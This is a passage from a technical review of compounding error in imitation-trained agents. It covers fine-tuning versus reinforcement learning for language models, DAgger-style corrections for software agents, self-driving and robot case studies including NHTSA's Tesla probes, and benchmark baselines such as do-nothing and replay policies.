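Later papers dispute the general claim on three grounds. One is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. Ren and colleagues reproduced the usual poor results on unfamiliar tasks when they trained for a single pass through their data. When they continued for eight passes, performance on several of these tasks first dipped, then recovered and rose above the starting level. For a fixed number of training steps, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. This shows that fine-tuning can generalize, but not that it generalizes as well as reinforcement learning.

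Another objection concerns the amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that reinforcement learning typically trains a model on many attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning uses one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem fell short. Fine-tuning on as many correct attempts as reinforcement learning used, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts closed it, perhaps because a failed solution still contains valid steps.

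The source of the data also mattered. Solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B helped less on the other tasks than solutions from a copy of the student already trained with reinforcement learning. The best mixture, 90% from that copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, beat reinforcement learning. However, it does not replace reinforcement learning, which is still needed to train the copy.

Some of the measured differences may also reflect answer format rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the student of Qwen3-14B scored 1.1%, far below random guessing. It probably gave many answers in a form the scoring program could not read. The reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7% on the same test, so formatting failures could account for a sizable part of the gap in the averages.

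*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning in models that handle images, but attributes this to the data and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse under changed rules, but the training objective does not make this inevitable.

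### When a model's own mistakes enter its context

A language model trained to continue its teacher's text must continue its own text when it is used. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is the language-model version of covariate shift. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch by comparing a student's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after its teacher's text. The difference grew as the texts got longer. This shows that the student drifts, but a student can drift in style without making more mistakes.

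*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

If a model has the same accuracy *p* at every turn and never corrects itself, its chance of an error-free run falls to one half after H turns, where

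H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model's chance of an error-free run falls to one half after about 69 turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance fell below one half within 15 turns because its accuracy per turn declined as the task went on.

The cause could have been either the conversation's growing length or the growing number of errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

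Both causes mattered. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to write a likely continuation of its context, and a likely continuation of a transcript full of errors contains more errors. This can happen even when the prompt contains all the information the task requires, unlike self-delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence about a hidden fact.

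The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and asking it to check its own work helped only partly. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward completing the task. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh at each turn.

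The thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history helped ordinary models too. A model can ignore its earlier answers in the running-sum task because the words and their values remain in the prompt, so it can recalculate the total. But an agent that has edited the wrong file can't undo the edit by ignoring its earlier messages. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks, including web shopping and simulated housework.

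### One early mistake

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) measured how far software agents drift from their teacher. The students had learned to fix bugs by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times on each of ten problems, converted the history up to each turn into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the student and teacher distributions. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing. Separate samples of the teacher's runs stayed close together, so the growth did not come simply from runs spreading out over time.

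A different path can still lead to a solution, so this distance does not show which step caused a failure. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, could identify the step because they used ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an egg. A program with full knowledge of the game calculates L(s), the smallest number of actions needed to finish from situation *s*. An action is a pivotal mistake if it increases this number:

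L(sₜ₊₁) > L(sₜ).

L is infinite if the task becomes impossible. The researchers tested three Qwen3 models, from 8 to 235 billion parameters, on 140 tasks with a limit of 30 turns. Of the failed runs, 59% contained a pivotal mistake. The first one occurred at a median turn of 8 to 12, depending on the model, and the agents then spent another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering.

The researchers replayed the 72 failed runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that contained a pivotal mistake, to test whether the mistake decided the result. Without help, 8% of the replays succeeded. When the program replaced the first pivotal mistake with the best action, 59% succeeded. Correcting a later turn helped much less.

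In another set of replays, the program left the mistake in place and chose only the next two actions. This raised success to 58%, almost as much as preventing the mistake. The model could therefore usually recover with a little guidance, but it did not recover by itself. In Ross and colleagues' bound, *u* represents the harm from one wrong action. Here, that harm was often small if a teacher took over immediately, but large if the student continued alone. These models had not trained on ALFWorld demonstrations, so the experiment shows how agents fail but does not prove that imitation caused the failures.

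### Why penalizing the mistake may not teach the recovery

The usual remedy for drift is on-policy data, meaning data from situations that the student itself reached. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token *y* with

A = log p_T(y) − log p_S(y),

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give the token after the same preceding text. Training makes the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Unlike ordinary distillation, this gives the student feedback on its own mistakes.

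In the PivotOPD experiments, on-policy distillation reduced failures overall but barely reduced those that followed a pivotal mistake. The teacher was a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model that received extra information. After training, the share of tasks the model failed fell from 79% to 56%, but the share it failed after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%.

The student had learned to avoid the particular mistakes: their median probability dropped from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. It had not learned what to do instead. The best action still had a probability below 0.01 at every pivotal turn examined. Training that relies on the student's own samples changes the score of a good action *a* by an expected amount of

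p(a) × (w(a) − average w),

where *p* is the student's current probability of the action and *w* is the feedback on it. If p(a) is 0.001, the change is tiny however good the feedback, because the student almost never tries the action.

PivotOPD therefore has a larger model name good actions at the suspected mistake and for a few turns after it. A copy of the student writes responses that lead to those actions, and the student trains on the responses even if it would never have produced them. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way recovered from pivotal mistakes more than three times as often as one trained with standard on-policy distillation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, PivotOPD raised another student's success rate by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for standard on-policy distillation.

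### Letting the teacher take over

DAgger, which adds the teacher's answers for situations the student reached to the training data, can also supply examples of recovery. But it is awkward to apply to language agents, as Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. Because the teacher gives only a single corrective action at each turn, there is no complete run whose result the software's tests can check. The teacher must also reprocess the growing history at every turn.

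Lauffer and colleagues let the student start a task, then switch to the teacher at a random point within the first 30 turns. The teacher receives the history as if it were its own and finishes the task. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug, after which the teacher found it, wrote a fix and tested it. The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on the teacher's part.

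Their larger student, with 32 billion parameters, started with some training on Claude's runs. Its results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete teacher runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete teacher runs | 40.0% |

The last two mixtures beat pure imitation with less data or about the same amount. The best result is only 20 problems out of 500 ahead of pure imitation, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. Scores also depend on the testing setup. One published model solved 40.2% of the problems according to its makers, but 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it.

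When the researchers trained on the student's part of each run as well as the teacher's, the score fell to 31.8%, which erased almost all the benefit. Repetitive runs also did harm, even though they had passed the tests. These runs contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. They made up less than 4% of the data for this student, but leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

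*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the student acts more often as training proceeds. The teacher supplies the correct answer for every turn, whichever model acted. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that two Qwen3 students solved after learning from a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

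| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with turns mixed at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement-learning figures come from a smaller set of 293 training problems, so they do not show what that method could achieve with equal data. DAgger's lead over fine-tuning is about 20 problems for the smaller student and 30 for the larger.

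Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With fine-tuning, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. Further training on situations the teacher had reached had made the student worse at imitating the teacher in its own. With DAgger, the difference stayed near 0.10.

Before fine-tuning, the smaller student submitted a solution to 52% of problems, and about 21% of its submissions were correct. After fine-tuning, it submitted a solution to 98%, and about 23% were correct. Most of the gain therefore came from finishing the task and submitting something, although the extra submissions may have come from harder problems. With DAgger, about 28% of submissions were correct.

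### Can the teacher help from text it would never have written?

On-policy methods assume that the teacher gives useful guidance in any situation the student reaches. Wang and colleagues question this because a teacher that has to continue a student's flawed reasoning is itself in an unfamiliar situation, a problem they call reversed exposure bias. They found that the teacher's next-token probabilities moved further from its usual ones as the student's text got longer.

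They also point out that the teacher gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, so its feedback mostly discouraged them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be true on average even if the teacher's feedback were excellent. The average of log p_S − log p_T over the student's own tokens equals the KL divergence between the two models, which is positive whenever they differ.

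The more informative result is that a training method based on this idea improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. The method monitors the student's reasoning and, when the teacher assigns a step too low a probability, goes back to the last sound step and lets the teacher continue from there. The training example includes both the student's error and the teacher's correction, so the student is shown how to recover.

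Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, found a related problem when a 30-billion-parameter teacher scored the answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Late in an answer, the teacher still disagreed with the student, but its scores varied less from token to token and no longer distinguished well between better and worse choices. The researchers tracked how strongly the teacher preferred its first choice to its second among the tokens the student was likely to write. When they ignored all feedback after a lasting drop in this preference, the student's average on five tests rose from 36.8% to 40.1%. Cutting off the feedback at random points worked less well, so the gain did not come merely from using less feedback.

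This problem seems to affect software agents less. In the first set of problems for the 32-billion-parameter student, 62% of the runs that Claude took over ended in a correct fix, compared with 36% of the runs that the student completed alone. Claude could get new information by rereading the files and running tests, which a teacher that only scores a finished chain of reasoning cannot do.

### When well-tuned fine-tuning is enough

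Xie and colleagues question whether on-policy distillation is worth the extra compute. They compared it with fine-tuning on the teachers' successful runs and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The two methods recovered nearly the same share of the teachers' gains. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation recovered 97.9% on a mixture of math, instruction following and database tasks, and fine-tuning recovered 98.2%. On three agent tasks, the figures were 99.3% and 99.0%. On-policy distillation took about 15 times as many GPU-hours on the mixture (383 against 26) and 23 times as many on the agent tasks.

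The choice of learning rate alone changed the fine-tuned model's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only the teachers' successful runs raised the share of the gains recovered by about 7 points for fine-tuning, but by at most 1.6 points for on-policy distillation. A comparison that skips either tuning the learning rate or filtering out failed runs can make fine-tuning look much worse than it is. Xie and colleagues therefore repeated four published comparisons with both steps included.

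| Comparison | Published: fine-tuning / on-policy | Repeated: fine-tuning / on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 25.7 / 31.2 | 32.1 / 32.6 |
| SKD | 18.7 / 25.3 | 22.3 / 25.1 |
| TCOD | 28.8 / 63.1 | 75.2 / 78.0 |
| ReOPD | 45.0 / 51.0 | 54.6 / 54.7 |

On-policy training kept a small lead in all four, but most of its published advantage disappeared. For TCOD, fine-tuning scored 65.7 in the first reproduction, before any extra tuning, so the original baseline may have had some other problem.

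The theory of behavior cloning makes this result less surprising. In the main experiments, each student had the same network and starting point as its teachers, so it could represent what they had learned. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning avoids the quadratic growth of errors under a condition close to this one.

The same oversight does not directly explain the software results. Lauffer's and Li's groups also filtered the teacher's runs for success before fine-tuning, though a better learning rate might still narrow their gaps. Their tasks may leave more room for drift, since a software agent can take up to 80 turns. The choice of teacher may explain why on-policy distillation performed weakly in the PivotOPD experiments. The teacher there was a copy of the student with extra information, while Xie and colleagues used specialists that had already learned the tasks.

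With larger, 8-billion-parameter teachers, the 1.7-billion-parameter student recovered 99% of the teachers' advantage on the agent tasks through fine-tuning and 73% through on-policy distillation. On tests outside those tasks, it lost 14.8 points with fine-tuning and 3.3 with on-policy distillation. Testing only the taught tasks would therefore have favored fine-tuning, despite its larger losses elsewhere.

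## What do records from real roads and workplaces show?

To blame a failure in the field on imitation, we need to know how the developer trained the agent and what went wrong. Ideally, we could also compare the agent with one that differed only in its training. Few public records meet these conditions. The best evidence comes from developers who built a purely imitative version, found that it failed and published what fixed it.

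### Waymo's ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes Waymo's early attempt to learn driving from recordings, which used about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The task was easier than driving from camera images because a separate vision system gave the network an overhead picture of the road, the traffic lights, the route and other road users, and a separate controller turned the network's planned path into steering and braking. To prevent the copycat problem, the researchers hid the car's past path in half of the training examples.

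In simulation, the imitator followed lanes and stopped for red lights and stop signs. But it often hit or got stuck behind cars parked along narrow streets. It also never recovered when the researchers started it away from the lane center before a curve.

Bansal and colleagues made three changes:

- **Disturbed paths.** A program shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to half a meter in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve that led back to the original path.
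- **Penalties.** The training loss also penalized plans that overlapped other road users or left the road. The recordings contained no collisions, so a network that copied them closely would rarely trigger the collision penalty. Some disturbed paths did run into other cars, which kept the penalty active throughout training.
- **Less imitation.** Copying a disturbed path that ends in a collision teaches the wrong behavior. The researchers therefore tried halving the weight of the imitation loss, or switching it off for a random half of the examples.

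They tested each version in 20 variations of each scenario.

| Training | Hit the parked car | Recovered from an off-center start |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half of runs | None |
| Disturbed paths | About half | At least half |
| Disturbed paths and penalties | About half | At least half |
| Disturbed paths, penalties, imitation at half weight | About half | All |
| Disturbed paths, penalties, imitation off for half the examples | 10% | All |

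Bansal and colleagues attribute the imitator's failures to compounding error. The recovery results support this well, because adding recovery examples was enough to fix at least half the runs. The parked-car results are less clear, because disturbed paths alone did not reduce collisions. Either drift was only part of the problem there, or the colliding examples canceled out the benefit.

When the last version in the table came up very fast behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The version with imitation at half weight handled these cases better.

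Waymo ran the last version of the model on a real car, where it handled turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues reported no failure rate for those drives. They wrote that the model was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. These results are from 2018 and do not describe the cars Waymo operates today.

### comma.ai's simulated practice

comma.ai, whose first steering network drifted out of its lane, now lets its driving policy practice in simulators built from recorded drives, as Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, explain. They give compounding error as the reason, and add that practice on real roads would be costly and impractical.

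One simulator estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image, then redraws the scene from the simulated car's position. It usually works only within four meters of the recorded position, and other drivers never react to the simulated car. The redrawn images also contain flaws that depend on how far the car has moved, and the policy learned to use these flaws as a cue, as Pomerleau's network had done with smeared lane markings. To discourage this, comma.ai adds noise to the features the policy extracts from each image, which limits how much detail they can carry.

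The other simulator is a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image from earlier images and the car's movement. comma.ai trained it on 400,000 one-minute recordings.

In both simulators, a teacher network supplies the correct action. It also receives later images from the same recording, up to several seconds ahead, and plans a path from the simulated position to where the human driver ended up. If the policy drifts left, this path leads back to the right. Without the later images, the teacher does not steer back from a bad position either. As in DAgger, the policy receives labels for the situations it reaches itself, but no person has to provide them.

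Goff and colleagues compared this training with ordinary imitation. They tested the policies in a third simulator, MetaDrive, with the car starting from slightly different positions in the lane.

| Measure | Imitation only | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centering tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane-change tests passed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Path error on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

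Of the road cases, this one gives the strongest evidence that imitation training caused the failures, because the developer compared the training methods directly. The imitation-only policy failed most of the tests, even though it had the lowest error on recordings.

comma.ai then released the two simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users, who made about 87,000 trips over roughly two months. The system steered for 48% of the distance with the first policy and 52% with the second. These figures measure use rather than safety, since drivers have to supervise the system and may switch it off for many reasons. They also cover only steering, because a conventional cruise control system set the speed. The field figures don't include the imitation-only policy, so the evidence against it comes from simulation.

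### Robots that learn from their own attempts

The robotics company Physical Intelligence also blames imitation directly. In a post on its website, *π\*0.6* (2025), the company says that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that reliable success is very hard to achieve. It attributes this difficulty to compounding error.

The accompanying paper, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), describes the company's remedy, Recap. A vision-language-action model first learns a task from demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.

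A second network learns to estimate a value V for each situation, equal to minus the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number if the attempt will fail. The software uses V to judge each action by what happens over the next N steps:

A = V(after N steps) − V(now) − N.

Suppose V is −100 now and −80 ten steps later. Then A is −80 + 100 − 10 = 10, because the robot made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. If V had risen only to −95, A would be −5. The software labels an action "positive" if A is above a threshold. It also gives this label to every correction by an operator. The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is on the job, the software sets the label to "positive".

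Training is therefore still largely supervised learning from recorded actions. But the recordings now include situations the robot reached on its own, and the labels let it learn from bad attempts without repeating them.

Recap more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. For box assembly, each round of training used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

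Amin and colleagues also tested whether practice could remove a particular fault. They laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the demonstration-trained policy fold it incorrectly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

These results fit the company's explanation but do not isolate the effect of compounding error. Successes per hour also depend on speed, which practice can improve even if the robot never drifts. No version in the comparison received extra demonstrations in place of an equal amount of practice. Using the robot's own attempts was not enough by itself, because two other reinforcement learning methods used the same data and struggled to improve on the demonstration-trained policy.

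The trained robots also completed long runs, including 13 hours of making espresso and 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These show that the robots can keep working, but the company does not give a failure rate for these runs.

Reports from paying businesses are less detailed. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a Weave Robotics robot running a Physical Intelligence model worked autonomously 92% of the time at a laundry business. Another company, Ultra, used the model to pack 165 items an hour in a warehouse with little human help.

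Physical Intelligence published a comparison in which adding Weave's own data to the model's early training reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50%. These models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so imitation can produce a commercially useful robot if people are available to step in. The improvement suggests that the earlier data covered Weave's laundry poorly, but we can't tell from it whether the robot's own errors or unfamiliar clothes caused the missed grasps.

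### What investigators have found about Tesla

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has several open investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that drives while a person supervises. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Cars drove through red lights or into lanes of oncoming traffic. Some stopped fully at a red light and then drove into the intersection. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable problem. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed it there.

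A car might leave a red light too early because its system misread the light or relied on a wrong map. The system might also have learned to start when neighboring cars start, which would be causal confusion. NHTSA has not attributed the incidents to any of these faults.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to provide a timeline for each reported crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including the signal the system perceived, any conflict with the map and the system's planned response. A timeline showing that a car correctly perceived a red light and still planned to go would rule out misreading. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain the causes and failure mechanisms, but not how it had trained the networks. Tesla can request confidential treatment for its answers.

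Another investigation points to a different cause. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned that FSD fails to detect when glare or airborne particles impair its cameras, or warns the driver too late. In several crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency's document does not mention imitation.

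In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). So far, the public file contains the allegation and three supporting videos, but no finding about whether it is true. If it is, the cars may have learned this from human drivers, who also speed in school zones, but a missed sign or an outdated map could have the same effect.

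Early explanations of a crash can be unreliable. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Less than a month later, federal investigators said the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

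### Why few failures have a known cause

Even a detailed record of a failure may not show why it happened. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that closes its gripper without securing a cup. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Each explanation needs separate evidence, and all three are possible whether or not the robot learned by imitation.

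Most modern systems also combine several training methods. For example, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving model that receives further training by reinforcement learning in a learned simulator. If such a system fails, outsiders can't determine whether learning from human driving or another part of its training was responsible without access to earlier versions of the model, which companies rarely provide.

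Public counts also miss many failures. The incidents in NHTSA's traffic-violation file came from complaints, media reports and crash reports that companies must submit. If a driver corrects a mistake in time and does not complain, the agency may never hear of it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that arrived months late, although the rules allow at most five days, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD*.

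The counts also don't give a failure rate. The 58 incidents came from a fleet of about 2.9 million vehicles, but calculating a rate requires knowing how far those vehicles drove with FSD switched on. NHTSA asked Tesla for those distances in its December 2025 request.

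## Which tests reveal the weakness before deployment?

Before release, developers can repeat the same situation in a simulator or laboratory with one thing changed, which nobody can do after a crash on a public road. This lets them separate causes that look alike in an accident report. The tests that take the least work come first, because they can show that a benchmark is too easy before anyone relies on an agent's score.

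### Baselines that should fail

A benchmark score means little until we know what a policy without the relevant skill would get. The developer builds a policy that lacks the skill on purpose and runs it under the same rules as the real agent. If it comes close to the best published score, a high score on that benchmark is no evidence of the skill. Different shortcuts need different baselines:

- A policy that repeats its last action shows whether copying is enough.
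- A policy that finds the nearest demonstration and replays it shows whether memory is enough.
- A policy without camera images, or without the instruction, shows whether the task requires them.
- A policy that does nothing shows whether the scoring rewards inaction.

Repeating the last action scores well on most recordings, so the developer should report a separate score for the frames where the teacher's action changes.

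*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a baseline of this kind for robot arms. The policy has about 90 million parameters, compared with billions in many vision-language-action models, and was not pretrained on robot data. It cannot process text, so it receives a code for each task instead of the instruction. The table compares its success rate with the best published result for a policy trained without reinforcement learning.

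| Benchmark | Small policy | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.0% | 97.9% |

A near-perfect LIBERO score therefore doesn't require a large model or any understanding of language. The small policy still receives information identifying the task, so it is at less of a disadvantage than a policy given a blank instruction. Its scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers tuned it for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions.

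When a baseline fails a test, its failure rules out only the shortcut that baseline uses. The small policy never succeeded on SimplerEnv, which tests policies in simulation after training on real robots. But Jiang, Tan and colleagues trained a separate, even smaller network for each SimplerEnv task, using 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in simulation close to the test conditions. These networks succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with a reported 92 for a 900-million-parameter model with broad training. A high score on SimplerEnv can therefore come from training data that resemble the test, without any ability to generalize.

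#### Replaying a demonstration

The simplest replay baseline restores a demonstration's starting scene and repeats the recorded actions with no camera input. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, reports that this worked for 3,222 of 4,112 demonstrations, or 78%. The rate was 98% for opening and closing things and 65% for insertion and assembly, where small differences in contact matter more. A policy that couldn't see would score well on a test that reused those starting scenes.

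A stronger baseline chooses which demonstration to replay. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded a real robot arm grasping a cup at 30 positions. Their lookup policy finds the stored image most similar to the current one and plays back the actions that followed it. Both this policy and a diffusion policy trained on the same data succeeded at all 30 positions, so testing at the demonstrated positions did not distinguish them.

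To see whether the diffusion policy was itself replaying, He, Liu and colleagues calculated

S = 1 − d/D,

where *d* is the average distance between the policy's planned motion and the closest demonstrated one, and *D* is the distance between the two closest demonstrations. S is 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a motion halfway between two demonstrations. The diffusion policy scored close to 1, even when a picture of a cat or dog replaced one of its camera views. These results come from a small dataset with one demonstration per position, and He, Liu and colleagues do not claim that they hold for larger ones.

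A demonstrator who always does the same thing would also produce high values of S, so the measure needs a control. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) compares both the policy's outputs and new actions from the demonstrator with the nearest training action. The policies' outputs often nearly matched a training action, while the demonstrator's new actions almost never did. Matches became rarer in conditions further from the training data, so the policies did not simply replay training actions everywhere.

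A robot that replays demonstrations can still pass a test that moves the object before the trial. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) describes a robot that retrieves a demonstration, estimates the object's pose and replays the motion without further feedback. It handled a wide variety of tasks but often failed at ones such as folding fabric, where the right motion depends on how the material responds. To measure the use of feedback, a benchmark needs tasks in which the object moves or deforms while the robot is acting.

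#### Doing nothing

Language agents especially need a do-nothing baseline. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned empty responses, without looking up any rules, passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The problem is much smaller on the retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing satisfied 5 of 115.

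These baselines don't show what a particular agent does. A capable agent also scores well on an easy benchmark, so the next step is to test the agent itself.

### Cue interventions

Lee's input swaps on the drone policy and the blank-camera test on VAD both follow a general procedure:

1. Choose a scene and a cue that the agent may rely on, such as its last action, its speed or a nearby object.
2. Change only that cue, and check that the change worked.
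3. Run the agent on both versions, with the same random seed if its output is random.
4. Compare the two actions with what the change should have caused.

The developer should check that the agent's action changes when the reason for it is removed and stays the same when something irrelevant is altered. Both checks are needed because an agent that reacts to every change would pass the first, and an agent that ignores every change would pass the second. Measuring how predictable an agent's actions are, as Wen and colleagues did, can suggest copying, but only an intervention identifies the cue the agent relies on.

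The same procedure can reveal missing information. The developer adds an input instead of changing one, as Mammadov and colleagues did when they showed their student the target corner. If the success rate rises sharply, the student had been missing the information that was added.

#### Removing the pedestrian

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, ran both kinds of check on six published driving models. They took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and used software to make two edited copies of each, one with the pedestrian erased and the background filled in, and one darkened and tinted to look like night. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the originals, 8.5% of the erased copies and 89.9% of the dark ones, so the edits mostly worked.

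Each model then planned 2.5 seconds of driving from each version. Yang and colleagues measured two distances, averaged over the plan:

- F is how far the plan moved when the pedestrian disappeared.
- I is how far it moved when the lighting changed.

A model that responds to people and not to lighting would have an F much larger than its I. For all six models, the average F was smaller than the average I.

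A plan can also move in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a reaction as avoidance only if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a meter, increased the distance to the pedestrian by at least half a meter, and changed the plan more than the lighting did. Of 1,476 combinations of model and scene, 35 qualified. In many scenes the recorded car was standing still and had no reason to react, so they repeated the test with the speed input set to 4 and 8 meters per second. They looked only at the 787 cases in which the model's plan without the pedestrian would have come within a meter of the person. Even without the lighting requirement, only 15 of these cases (1.9%) showed avoidance.

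SimLingo's plan moved toward the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13. The model had trained only in simulation, so unfamiliar images may explain part of its behavior.

Yang and colleagues turned such results into a pass-or-fail test. They combined four measures of safety into a score from −1 to 1 for how much seeing the pedestrian helped, and set the pass mark at 0.15. The six models scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the recorded human driving scored 0.57. The pass mark is their own choice, but a model that scored zero would fail at any reasonable mark.

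The test has two weaknesses. It is open-loop, so a model that would have braked a second later gets no credit. A speed of 8 meters per second can also conflict with images from a stationary car, and that mismatch alone may disturb the plan.

#### What the agent gives as its reason

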